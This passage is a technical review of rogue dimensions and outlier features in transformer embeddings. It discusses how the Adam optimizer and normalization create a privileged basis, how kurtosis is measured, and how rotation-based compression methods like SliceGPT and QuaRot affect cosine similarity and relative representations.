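No published study appears to have removed or rescaled only the rogue dimensions and then measured relative representations again. The closest is the cross-lingual study that set XLM-R's coordinate 588 to zero, which Parupudi cites on how removing outliers affects cross-lingual matching. It compared embeddings within one model and used no anchors, so it could not test whether two encoders produce similar relative representations.

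The missing experiment would use pairs of pretrained models with known rogue dimensions, such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. It would vary only the treatment of the embeddings and keep the anchors, the data and the type of classifier the same.

| Treatment before comparison with the anchors | If this restores most of the lost performance |
|---|---|
| Centering | the offset was the main problem |
| Centering, then rescaling only the rogue dimensions | their variance was the main problem |
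| Centering, then rescaling the same number of random dimensions | the choice of dimensions did not matter |
| Standardizing all coordinates | uneven variance was spread over many coordinates |
| Whitening, then cosine | the large directions did not lie along the axes |
| Whitened inner product | the lengths of the embeddings also mattered |

The rows run roughly from the mildest treatment to the strongest, so the important row is the first one that recovers the performance. Each condition would need a score for the encoder's own classifier as well as for a stitched one. Without both scores, the experiment could not distinguish anchor lists that contain too little information from lists that merely differ between encoders.

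The mismatch can also be measured directly. For each encoder, the matrix of cosines between inputs and anchors splits into a rogue part and a remainder, as shown earlier. For encoders 1 and 2, the difference between the two matrices is

R₁ − R₂ = (p₁q₁ᵀ − p₂q₂ᵀ) + (X₁′A₁′ᵀ − X₂′A₂′ᵀ)

The first bracket is the disagreement from the rogue dimensions, and the second is the disagreement from all the others. The first bracket has one such pair of terms for each rogue dimension. If it is small and stitching still fails, something other than the rogue dimensions is the cause. If it is large, rescaling the rogue dimensions should bring the two sets of anchor lists closer together and improve the stitched classifier.

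## Experiments that rotate a network's axes or change its optimizer

Standardization worked on word pairs in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, so the dominant directions in those layers must lie on or near the coordinate axes. The basic design of a transformer doesn't obviously explain this alignment. Experiments with rotated and retrained models show that much of it comes from the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training.

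### Why the axes should not matter

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each attention or feed-forward block multiplies a copy of this vector by a weight matrix, does its computation, multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds the product to the stream. Apart from normalization, the blocks therefore use the stream's coordinates only through weighted sums.

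If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation Q and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ, the two cancel, so the model's output stays the same even though every coordinate in the stream changes. A network has a privileged basis if its architecture or training treats its axes differently from other directions. Without a privileged basis, a large direction could point anywhere and should have about 1/√d of its length in each of the d coordinates. In XLNet, almost all of the length is in one coordinate.

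### Searching for the cause

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated what breaks this symmetry. The language model studied had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude, the paper's threshold for an outlier.

To avoid depending on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. For one token's vector x with d coordinates, it is

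kurtosis = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [ (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]²

where x̄ is the average of the token's own coordinates. They averaged the result over many tokens. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like draws from a normal distribution, and so do sums of such directions. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so a model without a privileged basis should score about 3. A vector with 180 in one coordinate and 1 or −1 in the other 767 scores about 730.

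The measured kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. Kurtosis therefore detects large values along the axes but not an equally large direction that runs diagonally across them.

They then tested possible causes one at a time.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Normalization without mean subtraction and with one learned scale instead of one per coordinate | kurtosis as high as before, or higher |
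| A random rotation of the trained model's weights | tiny changes in a loss of about 3.02 |
| Training with one fixed rotation between the stream and all the blocks | kurtosis about 3 in the stream, but high in the axes the blocks use |
| Training with a different rotation for every read and write | kurtosis about 3 in the stream and only slightly heavy tails inside the blocks |

The first test rules out normalization as the sole cause. The second concerns rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates might help, but the rotated model worked just as well. Both models trained with rotations also performed like the original, so transformers don't need special axes to learn.

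In the third and most informative test, the large values appeared along the axes in which the blocks store their weights, not along the stream's axes. They nearly vanished when each block had its own axes, which suggests that outliers build up when many blocks add to the same coordinate.

This pattern fits Adam, the optimizer used for most transformers, because Adam scales each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally. They had ruled out the other causes they knew of, but had not trained a model without Adam.

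### How Adam singles out the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps.

Rotating the axes changes the step Adam takes but not the step plain gradient descent takes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Gradient descent moves them in proportion to (−3, −1). On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its absolute value and moves in the direction (−1, −1). After a 45-degree turn of the axes, the same gradient has the coordinates (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves in the direction (−1, 1), which is (−1.41, 0) in the original axes.

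An optimizer is rotationally equivariant if rotating the starting weights rotates the whole course of training. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that an optimizer cannot have this property if it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry. Adam is still equivariant to reordering the axes and flipping their signs, because squaring the gradient entries commutes with reordering and removes the sign changes.

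Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation of the query and key weight matrices. Attention compares tokens using only the product of these matrices, so applying the same rotation to both within an attention head leaves the output unchanged. The two copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%.

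This does not explain why the difference appears as a few huge coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, list the exact mechanism as an open question, but they ran the missing comparison by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which is rotationally equivariant. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD.

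They call the result conclusive, which is too strong for one very small model. SGD also needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of the axes.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same contrast in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each weight's update separately, but only about 3 with SGD. The model trained with SGD again learned more slowly and ended with the worst predictions.

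Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, changes less. It rotates the gradients, applies Adam's scaling in the rotated axes and rotates the update back, so the scaling no longer follows the axes of the weights. They combined it with a version of attention that lets a head attend to nothing, and kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss in the model's performance. The attention change alone stopped attention from concentrating on the first position but left the outliers in place.

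### Architecture matters too

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, separated the effects of optimizer and architecture more fully. They calculated the root mean square of each coordinate over many inputs, then the kurtosis of those values without subtracting their mean. This kurtosis, K, is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and approaches d, the number of coordinates, when one is much larger than the rest.

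Outliers appeared with every kind of normalization the paper tested, including one with no learned scales. The paper reports that kurtosis rose by more than four orders of magnitude from its initial value, but by the paper's own definition, kurtosis can't rise more than 768-fold in a model with 768 coordinates.

They compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP, which applies the same scaling after rotating to axes derived from the gradients. They also designed the Outlier Protected block, a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. The table covers models with 125 million parameters, all trained at the higher of two learning rates. Lower perplexity is better, and the 8-bit columns show perplexity after the weights and activations were rounded to 8-bit integers.

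| Block | K, AdamW | K, SOAP | 8-bit perplexity, AdamW | 8-bit perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 | 59.0 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 17.04 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 15.60 | 14.87 |

Before rounding, all six models had a perplexity between 14.65 and 15.40, so the outliers weren't needed for good predictions. The Outlier Protected block also worked at a larger scale. In two 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, K averaged over 600 with standard blocks and peaked below 10 with Outlier Protected blocks, at about the same loss. Adam's scaling alone therefore doesn't produce extreme outliers. He et al. attribute them to the combination of this scaling with normalization layers.

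Raising Adam's ε is another test, because a large ε makes the optimizer's denominators more alike across parameters. In the standard 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also brought peak K below 10, but it slowed training considerably.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of outlier-free training in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used Muon, an optimizer that treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Muon writes the gradient as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the sizes of its independent directions, and replaces it with UVᵀ, so that all directions have equal size. They also gave each normalization layer a single scale and added trainable matrices next to the token embeddings to spread any large values over many coordinates.

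| Training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the token embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, including the token embeddings | 361.35 |
| Muon with one of the two architectural changes | 66.69 or 703.23 |
| Muon with both changes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon almost everywhere barely reduced the outliers, and eliminating them required both architectural changes, so Adam probably isn't the only cause. In earlier tests, a single normalization scale didn't help models trained with Adam, so each remedy may work only when the others are in place. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) likewise warns that researchers must separate Muon's effect from the architecture's.

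With all three changes, the model developed no outliers in a trillion tokens of training. After 4-bit rounding, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Attention still concentrated on the first tokens, so this concentration doesn't require massive activations. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) cites a similar result on a small artificial task, where switching from Adam to SGD removed massive activations but not the concentration of attention.

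Differences between optimizers are smaller in newer comparisons. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation among six optimizers, but higher learning rates raised the ratio for all of them. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in kurtosis when Muon replaced Adam during fine-tuning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a penalty on extreme activations that cut outliers from over 10,000 to below 20 without changing the optimizer.

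### Rotating a finished model

A model that already has outliers can lose them without retraining. Two methods for compressing language models rotate the residual stream and leave the output unchanged. The proof comes from Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, and relies on RMSNorm, a normalization that divides each vector by its overall size. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so

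RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q

with x written as a row. An arbitrary stretch wouldn't pass through normalization in this way. The conversion has four steps.

1. Many normalization layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. Fold these gains into the weight matrices that come next. If the model uses layer normalization, fold its mean subtraction into the matrices that come before.
2. Multiply the token embeddings by Q, so that the stream starts as xQ.
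3. Replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with QᵀW. Since xQQᵀW = xW, the block receives the same numbers as before.
4. Replace each matrix W that writes to the stream with WQ, so that every addition to the stream is in the new axes. Treat the output layer like any other matrix that reads from the stream.

SliceGPT rotates the residual stream onto its principal components and then deletes the components with the least variance. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot accuracy.

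*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates activations for a different reason, to make them easier to round to 4 bits. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. Spread evenly from −180 to 180, these are 24 apart, so rounding destroys nearly all the detail in coordinates of size 1. QuaRot uses a randomized Hadamard matrix, a rotation or reflection whose entries all have the same magnitude, which spreads a single large coordinate equally across all the coordinates. The rotated activations had no visible outliers, and rounding LLaMA-2 70B to 4 bits raised its perplexity by at most 0.47.

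### The distortion stays

Neither compression method was designed to improve similarity, and neither paper tests it, so the effects on rogue dimensions have to be inferred, mostly through simple algebra. Rotation turns the rogue axis into a diagonal direction that no longer stands out in any coordinate. It still distorts cosine similarity exactly as much as before, because rotation preserves every cosine.

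An identity from He and colleagues makes this precise. Write the embeddings of n inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The entries of XXᵀ are dot products between inputs, and those of XᵀX compare coordinates with each other. Both matrices have the same sum of squared entries. For embeddings of equal length, this gives

average of cos² over all pairs = K/d + C

where K is their kurtosis and C comes from the products of different coordinates. Rotation can't change the left-hand side. It only moves the total between K/d, which measures outliers on the axes, and C, which measures how strongly coordinates go together.

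If embeddings have 180 in one coordinate and randomly 1 or −1 in each of the other 767, K is about 733 and K/d is about 0.954, which accounts for nearly all of the average squared cosine. Rotating the embeddings to spread the large coordinate evenly lowers K to 1 and K/d to 0.001. C rises to 0.953, and the average cosine stays at 0.977.

As in the earlier worked example, the rotation doesn't affect centering or exact whitening, but it can undo the benefit of standardization. A model and its rotated copy would therefore produce the same text but different standardized similarities. This is easy to check by rotating GPT-2 and repeating the word-pair test. Raw cosines should match the human ratings exactly as well as before, while the match for standardized cosines should drop towards the level reached by centering alone.

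The inference applies to vectors taken directly from the residual stream. If the embeddings are taken after a normalization layer with learned gains, folding those gains into the next matrix removes their per-dimension scaling from the embeddings and can change the cosines. BERT's original design normalizes the stream itself, not just the copy passed to each block, so its gains can't simply be folded into the next matrix.

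By the same identity, C can be large even when K is low, so a model trained with Muon or SOAP to avoid outliers could still have a dominant direction that lies off the axes, where standardization would miss it. In models trained with AdamW, He and colleagues found that layers with higher kurtosis also had more similar inputs. In the worst layer, K passed 1,000 and the average similarity passed 0.8. But they note that this link depends on the optimizer, so low kurtosis under another optimizer isn't evidence of low anisotropy.

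Adam may also contribute to the anisotropy itself. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) argue that Adam's running average of squared gradients is one cause of anisotropic word embeddings. They report better embeddings with a modified version of Adam, an improvement that rotating the finished embeddings could not produce.

### Parts that work on single coordinates

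The freedom to rotate belongs to the residual stream, and several parts of a transformer do depend on particular coordinates.

- Normalization gains multiply each coordinate separately. The conversion above handles them by moving them into the weights.
- Inside a feed-forward block, the activation function changes each hidden value on its own. Rotating its input would change the result. QuaRot therefore rotates the values after this step, while the model is running, and cancels the rotation in the next weight matrix.
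- Rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use to encode word order, turn particular pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. A general rotation can't be folded into the weights before this step, so QuaRot applies it afterwards.
- The output layer gives each token in the vocabulary its own coordinate, and mixing those would change the predictions.
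- Rounding to a few bits treats each number separately, which is why outliers matter for compression. Even rotation doesn't solve this completely, since *OffQ* (2026) reports that activations still vary too widely for reliable 4-bit rounding.

"Basis-free" therefore describes the stream between blocks, where researchers usually take their embeddings, but not the whole network or training with Adam.

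### Three claims about basis-free structure

The idea that the relations between activations carry the structure, whatever the coordinate system, combines three claims that need different kinds of support.

1. Cosine similarities don't change when the axes rotate.
2. Separately trained networks differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.
3. Later layers depend only on the relations between activations.

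The claim about cosines is true by definition and needs no experiment. It holds even when a rogue dimension dominates the cosines, so it doesn't show that they describe anything useful.

The evidence is mixed on whether separately trained networks learn similar angles between their representations. Relative representations often transfer far better than ordinary coordinates, but researchers using angles alone could match only about a fifth of the anchors between language models. In Singh's experiment, two rotated copies of one transformer became different networks when trained with Adam, which adds to the doubts.

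Replacing Adam with SGD would not establish the claim either. SGD's equivariance relates two runs only if one starts as a rotated copy of the other, which is not true of two random starts. If randomly started runs end with the same angles, the data and the task must be the cause.

Neither of these claims supports the one about later layers. An ordinary block multiplies activations by fixed weights, so rotating only the activations changes the block's output, even though every cosine between activations stays the same. The compression methods preserve the output only because they rotate the weights too. They show only that the relation between activations and weights does not depend on the choice of basis.

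Attention comes closer to the claim, since it compares one token's activation with another's. For two tokens x and y, written as rows, and before any position encoding, the comparison is

x W_q W_kᵀ yᵀ

where W_q and W_k are the query and key matrices. Their product can enlarge some directions and ignore others, so two pairs of tokens with equal cosines can receive very different attention. Massive activations are a further difficulty, because some networks rely on a constant that centered similarities remove. A classifier trained on relative representations does depend only on relations between activations, but only because researchers designed its input that way.

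### A better metric

A defender of the relational view can reply that these problems concern cosine similarity, not relations in general. Many other measures are equally basis-free. Leaving aside the division by length, a large family has the form

s(x, y) = (x − μ)ᵀ M (y − μ)

with x and y now written as columns. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts. The measure is basis-free if μ and M turn with the axes. Centered dot products use the identity for M, and whitening uses the inverse covariance, C⁻¹. Both pass the test, while standardization, which uses a diagonal matrix of inverse variances, generally fails it.

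M can also be computed from the network's weights. If a block receives the residual stream through weights W, then M = WWᵀ compares inputs by the values the block receives. Rotating the stream's axes leaves this measure unchanged because W rotates with them, and the measure would give little weight to a rogue dimension that the block does not use. But it depends on the weights as well as the activations, so it supports a broader idea of relational structure than anchor similarities do.

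The whitened stitching results give the reply some support, although those experiments also changed the anchors. Whitening also changes the defender's claim, because the similarity of two inputs now depends on the covariance of a whole reference sample, and networks need to match only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. This is easier than matching up to rotation and scale, and Kornblith and colleagues' theorem implies that even unrelated networks can do it when there are too few inputs.
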